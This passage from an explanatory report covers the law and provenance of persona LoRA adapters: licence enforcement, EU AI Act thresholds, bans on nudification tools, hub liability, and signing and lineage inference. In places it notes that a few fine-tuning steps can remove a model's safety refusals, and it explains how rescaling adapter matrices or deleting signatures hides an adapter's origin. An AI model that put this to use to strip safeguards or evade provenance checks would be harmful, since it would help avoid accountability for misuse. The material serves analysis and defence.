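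A hobbyist who wants to chat with the sarcastic Gemma persona at home has little to worry about, provided they follow Google's use policy. A company should ask Maiya and colleagues what they intended and follow Google's terms whatever the reply, because adapter makers can't waive someone else's conditions on the base model.

### Has anyone enforced a model licence?

Companies that host their own models can enforce their terms by closing accounts. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no open-weight model developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. Their search is two years old, so it doesn't rule out a more recent lawsuit. They also describe no case in which a developer enforced its licence because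 someone had removed a model's safety training.

The nearest example is Meta's attempt to stop the spread of its first LLaMA model. In March 2023, Meta began sending takedown notices under US copyright law to sites hosting unofficial copies, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices. Those disputes were about access to the original weights, not modifications to them, and they did not establish whether Meta owned a copyright.

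A developer has several reasons not to sue the maker of an uncensored model. The maker may be anonymous, have no money and live abroad, and a judgment would not remove the copies already shared. The developer might also lose on copyright, which would weaken its licence against everyone else, including competitors. And many base models give their developers nothing to enforce. For example, many uncensored models are versions of Qwen, and Alibaba has released much of that family under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

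A complaint to a hub is cheaper than a lawsuit and doesn't require the developer to prove ownership in court. Hugging Face relied partly on a licence when it removed the singing Xi Jinping, and Meta could ask it to remove uncensored Llama models on similar grounds. But removing adapters this way would give developers a lot of control over what people may publish, including novelists' villains and research that embarrasses the developer. Henderson and Lemley think private licences are the wrong tool and would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

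## Who is legally responsible for a shared adapter?

Often, nobody in particular is legally responsible for an ordinary text persona. A company that runs the character for customers has duties in the EU, the UK and some US states, and a hub may have to act once someone reports an illegal file. The hobbyist who made the adapter is usually subject only to the general law on privacy, defamation and crime. The law is much stricter about tools for making sexual images of real people or children.

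### Four parties

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a workshop the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024, describes who does what in developing and distributing open models. Model providers train the base model, and the people who modify it are called "model adapters". Hosting services distribute the results, and application developers turn them into products for the public. Someone who loads an adapter at home does a little of the application developer's job themselves, so there may be no company at the last step of the chain.

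Each party can do something different about the same harm. To prevent sexual deepfakes, for instance, the developer can screen the training data, the adapter maker can add a filter, the hub can ban models made for the purpose, and the application developer can let victims report images. Partnership on AI warns that with this many parties, some responsibilities can go unmet.

These are recommendations. The law divides up responsibility in its own way, and in the EU it starts with the developer.

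### The developer of the base model

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must document the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases the model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation.

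The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which gives its provider heavier duties. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That is enough to make it a general-purpose model but only a fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. Unless the Commission uses its power to single the model out, these rules don't require the developer of the kind of base model hobbyists typically use to test its safety, let alone how well its refusals survive fine-tuning.

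The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, giving companies more time to prepare for its rules on high-risk systems. The amendments did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

### When an adapter maker becomes a provider

According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission treats a person who modifies a general-purpose model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such an effect when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Without a threshold, every change to a model would make someone a provider, and hundreds of thousands of hobbyists would have to write copyright policies.

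For a persona adapter, the comparison is lopsided. Suppose a maker tunes the same 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, roughly a hundred novels:

Tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

Threshold: ⅓ × 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is 500,000 times higher. The first figure is also a maximum for one pass through the data, because LoRA skips part of the usual calculation. The maker would need around 5 trillion tokens of dialogue to reach the threshold, while the AdelieAI recipe uses 60 to 120 pairs of lines.

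Many makers won't know how much computation it took to train their base model. Freshfields reports that those who can't estimate it should use a third of 10²³ instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The lower figure is still about 70,000 times the computation used in the tuning run.

The test applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that when the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result remains part of the same model, however much computation the fine-tuning takes. An outsider who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification.

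The European Commission's *General FAQ* still uses the one-third test and adds that most fine-tuning will fall below it. But the test is only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. The guidelines do not bind providers. They also do not cover liability, so a maker far below the threshold could still lose a lawsuit.

### Is computation the right measure?

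Training compute is a poor measure of an adapter's danger, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computation. Any compute threshold low enough to cover such adapters would also cover the hub's harmless personas, such as penguins and noir detectives.

The one-third rule also gets more lenient as base models get bigger. Someone who uses 5 × 10²² operations to retrain a model becomes a provider if the original training took 10²³, but not if it took 10²⁵. The larger model is probably far more capable, and so more dangerous without its safeguards. The rule makes more sense as a test of whether the result is a new model than as a measure of danger.

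A more accurate measure of capability would not help much either, because removing refusals makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests but hardly changes what it can do. The term "systemic risk" might cover this change, but the Act reserves it for the most advanced models.

One argument for the European Commission's use of computation is that a maker can estimate it in a minute, before uploading anything. A safety test takes longer, and somebody has to decide which questions to ask and how many bad answers are too many. The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" in its definition of a general-purpose model, and says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller developers could apply easily.

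Lowering the threshold would accomplish little anyway, because a provider below the systemic-risk level has to describe the training data and respect copyright, but need not check whether the model still refuses to help with fraud. Computation is a reasonable basis for assigning the first two duties, but the wrong one for deciding who is responsible for a model's safety.

### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective program can therefore claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. This includes medically recognised psychological injury, which matters for AI companions. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

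Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. An adapter that removes refusals could well qualify, even if making it took little computation. A developer might reply that it had foreseen such changes, since everyone in the field knows that people make them.

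Most hobbyists will not be liable because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software on a public repository is not in itself a commercial activity. If a company builds a free adapter into a paid companion app and the adapter is defective, the company, not the volunteer, is liable. The exclusion is harder to apply to a maker who takes donations or advertises a paid version, or whose licence restricts use so much that the adapter may not count as open source.

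The EU had also planned a directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to sue over carelessness, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Such claims still depend on each country's law.

American courts have begun to apply product liability to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed that reasoning. California's AB 316, which took effect that same month, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That would include an adapter maker, but the victim would still have to find the maker and prove the rest of the case.

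### Tools for sexual images

The law bans tools most explicitly when they make sexual images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, and both began to apply on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or "similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

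A supplier breaks the new rules if its system is intended for making such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and its design makes the material a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". A user breaks the rules only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so someone who gets a nude image by accident does not break them.

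The European Union's suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Only the first two affect the weights that people download, and fine-tuning can undo refusals. The regulation partly allows for this. When people get around a safeguard, the supplier must take only those corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the regulation gives open-source release as an example.

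It is unclear what counts as a significant modification. Retraining an image model surely does, but someone using a published adapter only has to download it and select it from a menu. If a court looked at the user's effort, the developer of the base model might be liable for every popular undressing adapter, whereas if it looked at the change to the model, the developer would not be liable and attention would shift to the adapter maker. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports a warning from the group AlgorithmWatch that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others would cripple independent research and leave the market to a few large companies.

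Köver, a journalist at netzpolitik.org, thinks the new rules address this concern. On her reading, a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, has made a separate system and is liable for it. This isn't explicit in the amended article, but the Act's general definition of a provider would support her reading when the person offers a complete, working system.

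The bans cover "AI systems", and an adapter is not a complete system. Under the Act's original recitals, even a whole model is only a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become one. Neither the new bans nor their recitals mention adapters. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary from a Swedish digital-rights site, Alexandersson (2026) argues that anyone who makes a LoRA adapter to undress people is the provider of a banned system and may not upload it. But Alexandersson also says it is not obvious that the bans cover the distribution of bare weights.

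A second obstacle is that the Act defines supplying something on the market as doing so in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. A company's free download can meet that definition, but a hobbyist's may not. A court might disregard both obstacles for a file whose only purpose is undressing people, but no court has yet had the chance to decide. The Commission's interpretation isn't final either, because it is taking comments on draft guidelines about the bans until 8 January 2027.

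Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the cap for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two amounts. A firm with a turnover of €200,000 therefore risks a fine of at most €14,000.

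National authorities do most of the enforcement. In Germany this falls to the federal network agency, which Köver says has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work under the Act. These authorities will have many cases to handle. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom are women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that combined their biography or portrait with a link to an undressing tool. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to also cover these gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

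Criminal law may apply more directly to adapter makers. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed for creating child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The definition of a tool includes information in electronic form, so it doesn't matter whether an adapter counts as a system. New offences often start some time after an Act passes, so this one may not yet be in force. In the EU, negotiators agreed in June 2026 on a criminal directive covering AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce such material. It still needs formal adoption, according to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026). US federal law punishes people who make or share the images but has no separate offence for the tools, though Tennessee created one in 2025.

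### What these laws leave out for text

Almost all of this concerns pictures, video and sound. "Similar material" could conceivably include text, but the European Union explains realism in terms of a person's face, voice or body. The ban on child abuse material relies on 2011 definitions that cover visual depictions and live performances. A text persona that describes sex with a real neighbour therefore probably falls outside both bans. If its maker added a clone of the neighbour's voice to the package, the first ban could apply.

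Two older bans in the European Commission's *AI Act*, on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, do cover text and have been in effect since February 2025. A companion built to frighten lonely users into buying credits could violate them. But the system has to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which is hard to prove for a character that is merely too agreeable. These bans also apply to systems, so it is again unclear whether they cover adapters.

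Data protection law is more promising when a persona imitates a real person. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a 2024 opinion that a model built to reproduce the personal data it was trained on is not anonymous. One of its examples was a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone to mimic their voice. The same reasoning should apply to "Anna", the hypothetical adapter trained on a former partner's messages. The exemption for household activities doesn't cover publishing to the whole internet, so the maker would need a legal basis for using the former partner's messages and might have to delete the file if she objected. To object, she would need to know that the adapter existed and who had made it.

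### The hub

A hub's legal responsibility depends heavily on where the complaint is made. In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for users' files as long as it doesn't know they are illegal and acts quickly once it does. The host doesn't have to search everything it stores, but it must give people a way to report illegal material and tell uploaders why it removed or restricted their files. Larger platforms must also offer an internal appeal and suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal material.

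These duties apply to illegal content, which the Digital Services Act defines broadly enough to include a file whose distribution breaks another law. If the AI Act prohibits an undressing adapter, a hub that receives a well-supported report of one must act. Alexandersson expects the new bans to affect hubs this way but is unsure how many files hubs will remove. A companion adapter that flatters its users is not illegal, so a hub has no duty to remove it when someone reports it.

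The Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for removal, and its strongest duties apply only to the largest services, as Shultz and colleagues point out. Services with over 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create for society. Hugging Face does not seem to be among them. When the bans took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. It did not ask Hugging Face, although AI Forensics had found in its audit that many people were trying to use the hub for this kind of abuse.

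American law protects hosts even when they know about a problem. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. If Anna reported the adapter and the hub ignored her, Section 230 would probably still defeat a claim against the hub for invasion of privacy. It does not block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the intellectual property exception covers a person's right under state law to control the commercial use of their identity, so Anna's chances could depend on where she sued.

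The protection is weaker when the hub runs the model. The uploader provided the adapter but did not write what the character said to a particular visitor. A court could decide that the hub helped create those words.

The Take It Down Act, a US law signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. Shultz and colleagues report that the UK now also has a 48-hour rule. The US law covers visual depictions, so it would apply to sample images on an adapter's page, but probably not to the adapter file and certainly not to a text persona.

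The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that host users' content to assess the risk of illegal material and take it down swiftly when they learn of it. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, confirmed that the Act covers services where users create and share chatbots, and mentioned bots that imitate real people, living or dead. That clearly includes Character.AI. The Act less obviously covers a hub that only distributes files, but users still upload adapters there for others to download. Here too, the hub must remove content only if it is illegal, although services that children are likely to use have further duties.

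### Whoever runs the character

A company that turns an adapter into a public chatbot has the clearest duties of the four, and they apply wherever the adapter came from. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required the provider of a system that talks to people to make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Releasing the system as open source does not remove the duty. If a role-play website used one of the religious adapters whose characters answered as human believers, it would have to tell visitors in some other way that they were talking to an AI, such as with an on-screen notice.

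The provider must also mark generated content, including text, in a machine-readable form. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026, according to Jarovsky. The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, which could excuse many failures to comply. In 2024, Partnership on AI found no robust way to mark text and noted that people who run an open model can skip the marking step.

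Some American states regulate companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who operates a companion chatbot platform for people in the state. The operator must disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 also requires a procedure for handling talk of suicide, and requires reminders for users of every age.

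Persona adapters may make these laws harder to obey, because a trained character tends to stay in role even when instructed to drop it. An operator can get around this with a separate program that detects signs of crisis and interrupts the character. The state laws don't help a person running the same adapter at home, because they regulate platform operators, and neither the home user nor the adapter maker operates a platform.

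Home users have few duties under the AI Act, because its definition of a deployer, meaning someone who uses an AI system, excludes personal, non-professional use. Alexandersson writes that making a nude image of someone without consent on a home computer directly violates Article 5, but that reading seems too broad given this exclusion. National criminal law fills much of this gap for sexual images, as Alexandersson also notes. It also applies to text if someone uses a persona to threaten, defraud or harass another person. If the only person harmed is the user, there may be no one to hold responsible, since the maker gave the adapter away and the user chose to run it.

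For a text persona adapter that does not imitate a real person, the position is roughly this:

| Party | Main duties | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | EU: copyright policy, training summary and, for some, documentation; risk assessment for the largest models | No general duty to make refusals survive fine-tuning |
| Adapter maker | General civil and criminal law; EU product liability if the supply is commercial | Far below the computation threshold; no duty to test the adapter |
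| Hub | EU and UK: act on illegal files it learns about; US: very little for text | A harmful persona may be perfectly legal |
| Company that runs the character | EU: disclose that it is an AI, mark its output; California and New York: suicide procedures and reminders; product liability | May know little about how the adapter was trained; small foreign sites are hard to reach |
| Person who runs it at home | General civil and criminal law | No operator to notice a crisis or step in |

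## Can a provenance record show where an adapter came from?

A provenance record is a statement of who made a file, what they made it from, and how. With existing tools, the maker of a persona adapter can easily prove that the file is unchanged and that it came from a particular key or account. Proving what went into the training is much harder, and few hobbyists could do it today. If someone removes the record, investigators may still be able to work out which base model the adapter belongs to, but not who made it.

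### Three claims and their tools

A record can make three claims, which need different kinds of proof:

| Claim | Tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | Checksum | Who made the file |
| This account or key holder issued it | Digital signature | Whether the issuer made it or copied it |
| The maker produced it from these inputs by this process | Attested training | Whether the inputs were lawful or harmless |

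A bill of materials is a standard form for writing such claims down, and proves none of them by itself.

### Checksums

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, often called a checksum. The usual function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same checksum, and any change to the file gives a completely different one. To check a download, a user computes its checksum and compares it with the one the maker published.

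muset-ai's *PALATE-LoRA* is a small real example. It contains five adapters, each of which simulates how one anonymous research participant interacts with a chatbot. Next to the five folders is a file called checksums.json, which lets a user notice a damaged or swapped adapter. But that file is in the same repository as the adapters, so someone who took over the account could replace both.

A checksum offers more protection if the maker also publishes it outside the adapter's repository. *Audit Before You Merge* prints the first 16 characters of the SHA-256 hash of each of its six main adapters in the paper, so readers can tell if an adapter file in a repository has changed since.

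muset-ai also names the base model, lists the training settings and gives a public command that rebuilds the training examples from a published dataset. A stranger could therefore repeat the training and see whether the result behaves similarly. Few makers offer that much, though even this card does not give the exact revision of the base model.

### Signatures

To sign a file, the maker generates a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The maker keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A signing program combines the private key with the file's hash to produce a signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the file, but only someone with the private key could have produced the signature.

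In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a standard way to sign models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that hashes every file in the bundle, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. One signature can cover both an adapter's weights and its configuration file, so if someone pairs the real weights with a configuration that names a different base model, the signature check will fail. The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the adapter, but people can easily omit the signature when they copy the adapter.

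To verify the bundle, a user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. The user also has to know whose key to expect, because a valid signature from an unknown key proves only that someone with that key signed the file.

The standard accepts certificates as well as bare keys, which need not be linked to any name. It also works with Sigstore, a free service that lets people sign by logging in to an existing account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, to check such a signature, the verifier enters the signer's claimed identity and the company that confirmed it. In an example in PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, these are a Gmail address and Google's login service. The signature in that case shows that the signer controlled the email account, but it doesn't establish their legal name.

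Google (2023) argued that with model signing, a tampered model would either fail verification or lead directly back to the attacker. The second claim is optimistic, because the trail may end at a stolen or throwaway account. Google acknowledged that signing leaves some questions about a model unanswered, and proposed adding SLSA, a specification for describing how software was built.

HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF standard, says that Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's hub Kaggle are adopting it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by CoSAI, another industry coalition, treats signing as the foundation for tamper-proof records of a model's other details.

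### What hubs record today

On Hugging Face, an adapter's model card and its configuration file can both name the base model, and the uploader can edit both.

In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the hub in March 2026 and found usable information about the base model for only 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% lacked it. Few of the models without this information can be originals that have no base model, because Lan and colleagues count 99.6% of the hub's models as derivatives. They add that the information is often unreliable even where it exists, because users copy it from other repositories.

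Adapters may have better records, because the training software fills in part of them. The best evidence comes from image adapters. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) collected 63,288 of them from a large hosting platform and identified the base model family for 98.1%. But fewer than a quarter had detailed training information, and whether they had it depended largely on which program the maker had used. One program, used for 45% of the adapters, saved little more than the base model, the amount of training and a trigger word. Better defaults in a few popular programs would probably improve records more than asking thousands of hobbyists to write longer model cards.

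For text adapters, *Audit Before You Merge* shows how much the base-model entry matters. Of the 62 adapters in its random sample that loaded, 41 listed a different base model from the one the researchers had searched for, which is often harmless. But another adapter had a real conflict between its hub page, which described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, and its configuration file, which listed Llama 3. When the researchers added it to a merge of four sound adapters, the model's score on school maths problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. A quick comparison of the model's answers to ten short prompts, with and without the adapter, had shown nothing unusual, but the base-model entry in the configuration file revealed the problem immediately.

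Software can fill some of the gaps. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse were empty. They trained classifiers to predict missing entries from a model's configuration file and tags. The classifiers predicted the type of model correctly for 97.7% of models and the task for 91.3%. Type and task are technical facts that leave traces in the files, but a licence is the owner's decision, so predicting one doesn't give anyone permission to use the model.

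### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that software can read. The two main formats for ordinary software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for information about AI, such as training datasets and intended use.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate CycloneDX bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. About 73% of the bills included a licence and 39% a dataset, but only 211 had a meaningful description of the model. Every bill had all the required fields, but this is weak evidence of completeness because those fields include basic items such as a serial number.

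The score also measures only whether an entry exists. The tool takes its information from the repository, so if a model card names the wrong base model, the bill will too.

### How MinT keeps track of adapters

A company that runs its own adapters can keep much better records than a public hub. *MinT* (2026), by the company Mind Lab, describes a service for training and running very large numbers of LoRA adapters on shared base models. *On the Scaling of PEFT* presents the service as infrastructure for a future where many people have a personal adapter that stores their preferences and habits.

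MinT separates an adapter revision from a policy record. The revision is a fixed copy of the adapter, saved at one point in training. The policy record contains what the service needs to manage the adapter over time, including the compatible base version, the rank, the latest training checkpoint and the list of saved revisions. Before MinT runs a revision, it checks that the adapter matches the base model already in memory. If a computer crashes before the service has recorded a new revision, nobody can select the unfinished files. Mind Lab tested the system with a catalogue of a million adapters.

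Test scores refer to a particular revision, so a good result for version 2 cannot carry over to version 3 unnoticed. This guarantee is modest, and *Macaron-V1* (2026), which also describes MinT, says that reconstructing a whole reported run requires other files too.

A hub could adopt fixed revisions fairly easily. But MinT's records are reliable because one operator runs the training and writes them, whereas adapters on Hugging Face are trained on other people's computers.

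### Proving what went into the training

Attested training tries to solve this problem by producing evidence during training. One approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter it. The processor measures the program inside and signs a report, which outsiders can check against the manufacturer's keys. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that this still requires trust in the manufacturer and an up-to-date list of expected measurements.

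Most widely available trusted execution environments protect ordinary processors, not the graphics cards used for training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore runs most of the calculation on an unprotected graphics card and has the protected processor recheck random parts. *PAL*M* (2026) extends attestation to systems that combine both kinds of chip, but cites TEE.fail, an attack that breaks these environments by tapping the connection to the computer's memory. A hobbyist who trains at home has the physical access this attack needs, so attestation is more convincing when it comes from a rented machine in a data centre.

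*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a method that needs no special hardware. At each training step, software records a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after. Each record is linked to the previous one, so deleting a step breaks the chain. The software also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer than usual. The practical version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine. It assumes that a dishonest trainer cannot forge or alter this program, but a skilled attacker might be able to.

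Random checks would need adjusting for persona adapters. Qi and colleagues undid much of Llama's safety training with only five updates. If the software repeated a random 1% of training steps, it would miss all five falsified steps 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). Adapter training is often short enough for the software to repeat every step.

Even perfect attestation proves only that the maker trained the adapter on a particular file. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which uses mathematical proofs to tie fine-tuning to declared data, calls such verification hollow without credible claims about the data. If the file contains a former partner's private messages, the adapter will violate her privacy even though the proof is valid.

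### A sample record

Suppose a hobbyist known online as Wren makes a patient algebra tutor for a Qwen model. A thorough record might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry | What a stranger can check |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Algebra Tutor, version 3; weights 7c1e…90ab; configuration e25d…1f06 | Whether both files are unchanged |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, revision 5b0f…c2d7 | Whether this revision exists and the adapter fits it |
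| Training data | 800 dialogues by Wren, 400 by a larger model, no real pupils; dataset 41aa…73e9 | Nothing, unless Wren shares the dataset |
| Process | LoRA at rank 16, three passes; script b860…2d4f | Whether repeating it gives a similar adapter, if Wren shares the script and data |
| Parent adapters | Started from Patient Explainer, version 2, d3f8…06bc | Whether the parent exists and resembles the tutor |
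| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Whether Wren offers these terms, but not whether Wren had the right to |
| Maker | Wren's public key and signature | Whether the holder of that key signed the record |

Wren could save this as a text file and include it in the signed manifest with the adapter. The file could also link to test results, which need their own evidence. The dataset's hash has some value even while the data stay private, because in a later dispute Wren can show the dataset to a court or a hub, which can confirm that it is the one Wren originally committed to.

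### What happens to the record

If someone re-uploads the whole folder under a new account, the hashes still match and the signature still points to Wren's key. But the copier can delete the signature and sign the same files with a different key. Both signatures would be valid, and neither would prove who trained the adapter. A dated public log could show that Wren signed first. That would be useful evidence but not conclusive, because a thief might sign an unpublished adapter before its maker does.

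Merging the tutor into Qwen produces new files with new hashes. Wren's signature remains valid for the adapter but does not cover the merged model. Whoever does the merge needs to write a second record that identifies the adapter and the base model by their hashes. Others can then verify that record by repeating the merge with the same software and settings and comparing the results.

Quantisation changes the hashes again, so it requires a third record. This step too is often repeatable if the record gives the tool, its version and its settings. A few large redistributors could help a great deal by adding records automatically.

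Someone who wants to hide an adapter's origin can defeat all of this by deleting the record and changing the file's hash, without altering the tutor's behaviour. An adapter's correction is the product BA, so doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes the whole file, and therefore its hash, but leaves the correction the same. Few adapters have signed records today, so a missing one would not look suspicious.

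### Inferring ancestry from weights and answers

When the record is gone, a model's family may still be identifiable from its weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) remove a pattern common to trained models and compare what is left. In their benchmarks, every descendant scored higher than every unrelated model, even after LoRA merging or quantisation. The language models in these tests had only about 30 million parameters, but the method also correctly sorted ten public models into three relatives of LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated ones.

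The score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two models came first. It could confirm that a merged tutor comes from Qwen, but so do thousands of other models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to determine which model came first by measuring how well each predicts chosen texts, since a child model inherits some of its parent's fit to the parent's training examples. The paper tests this method on 25 family trees.

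Other methods need only a model's answers, so they can work on a chatbot whose files are private. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives models 1,000 unfinished sentences and compares how they continue. The results on two sets of models were:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Derived models it found | 83% to 86% | 66% to 68% |
| Claims of descent that were correct | 98% to 100% | 93% to 95% |

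So it missed up to a third of the descendants. False matches would also be a bigger problem on a real hub, where nearly all pairs of models are unrelated. If a test wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, comparing one model with 3 million others would produce about 30,000 false matches.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) ranks possible base models by comparing models' internal responses to 250 factual prompts. In tests on five models with known bases, the right base came first once and second four times. This is accurate enough to shortlist likely bases, but not to accuse someone of using a particular one. Heavy quantisation also leaves little margin for distinguishing a copy from a different model. A model and its 4-bit copy had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.85, while two different models reached 0.81.

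A model's developer may have better evidence if they kept the order of the training examples. Models memorize recent examples more strongly than earlier ones, and the developer can look for that pattern in a suspect model or its text, as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) explains. By contrast, *Stemma* (2026), another test based on answers, assumes that nobody has changed the suspect model or its interface to avoid detection, but someone who strips records on purpose may well make such changes.

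### Do these methods work on adapters?

There is less evidence about separate adapter files. The most relevant study, by Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, uses adapters for image classification. They compare the complete corrections of two adapters, D₁ and D₂, with a standard measure of similarity:

similarity = (D₁ · D₂) / (‖D₁‖ ‖D₂‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching numbers from the two corrections and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the size of each correction. Two identical corrections score 1. Under certain assumptions, adapters for the same task on different base models should score close to 0, typically within about 0.007 in one worked example. Adapters trained separately on the same base model tend to score higher, because training starts by changing both in the same direction.

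Kawamoto and colleagues identify an unknown adapter's base model by comparing the adapter with reference adapters for each candidate model and choosing the closest group. This worked reliably on seven versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text. But an investigator would need reference adapters for the same task, and it is unclear what counts as the same task for personas. For example, reference adapters for algebra tutors might not help identify the base model of a pirate persona.

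Kawamoto and colleagues could also detect a known adapter inside a sum of several, when the others came from different base models. People who combine personas normally use adapters for the same base model, which makes detection harder. Two adapters trained independently for the same base and task can be very similar, so the test might wrongly flag one hobbyist's Sherlock Holmes adapter as a copy of another's. It is much better at catching a direct copy. Doubling B and halving A would not hide the copy, because the similarity would still be 1.

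*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that an adapted model can also reveal the general subject of its training data, even through its answers to neutral prompts. But the study used one small base model and 36 main training runs, and under its strictest analysis the method based on weights did no better than chance. Knowing that an adapter learned from medical text also doesn't show whose messages were in its training data.

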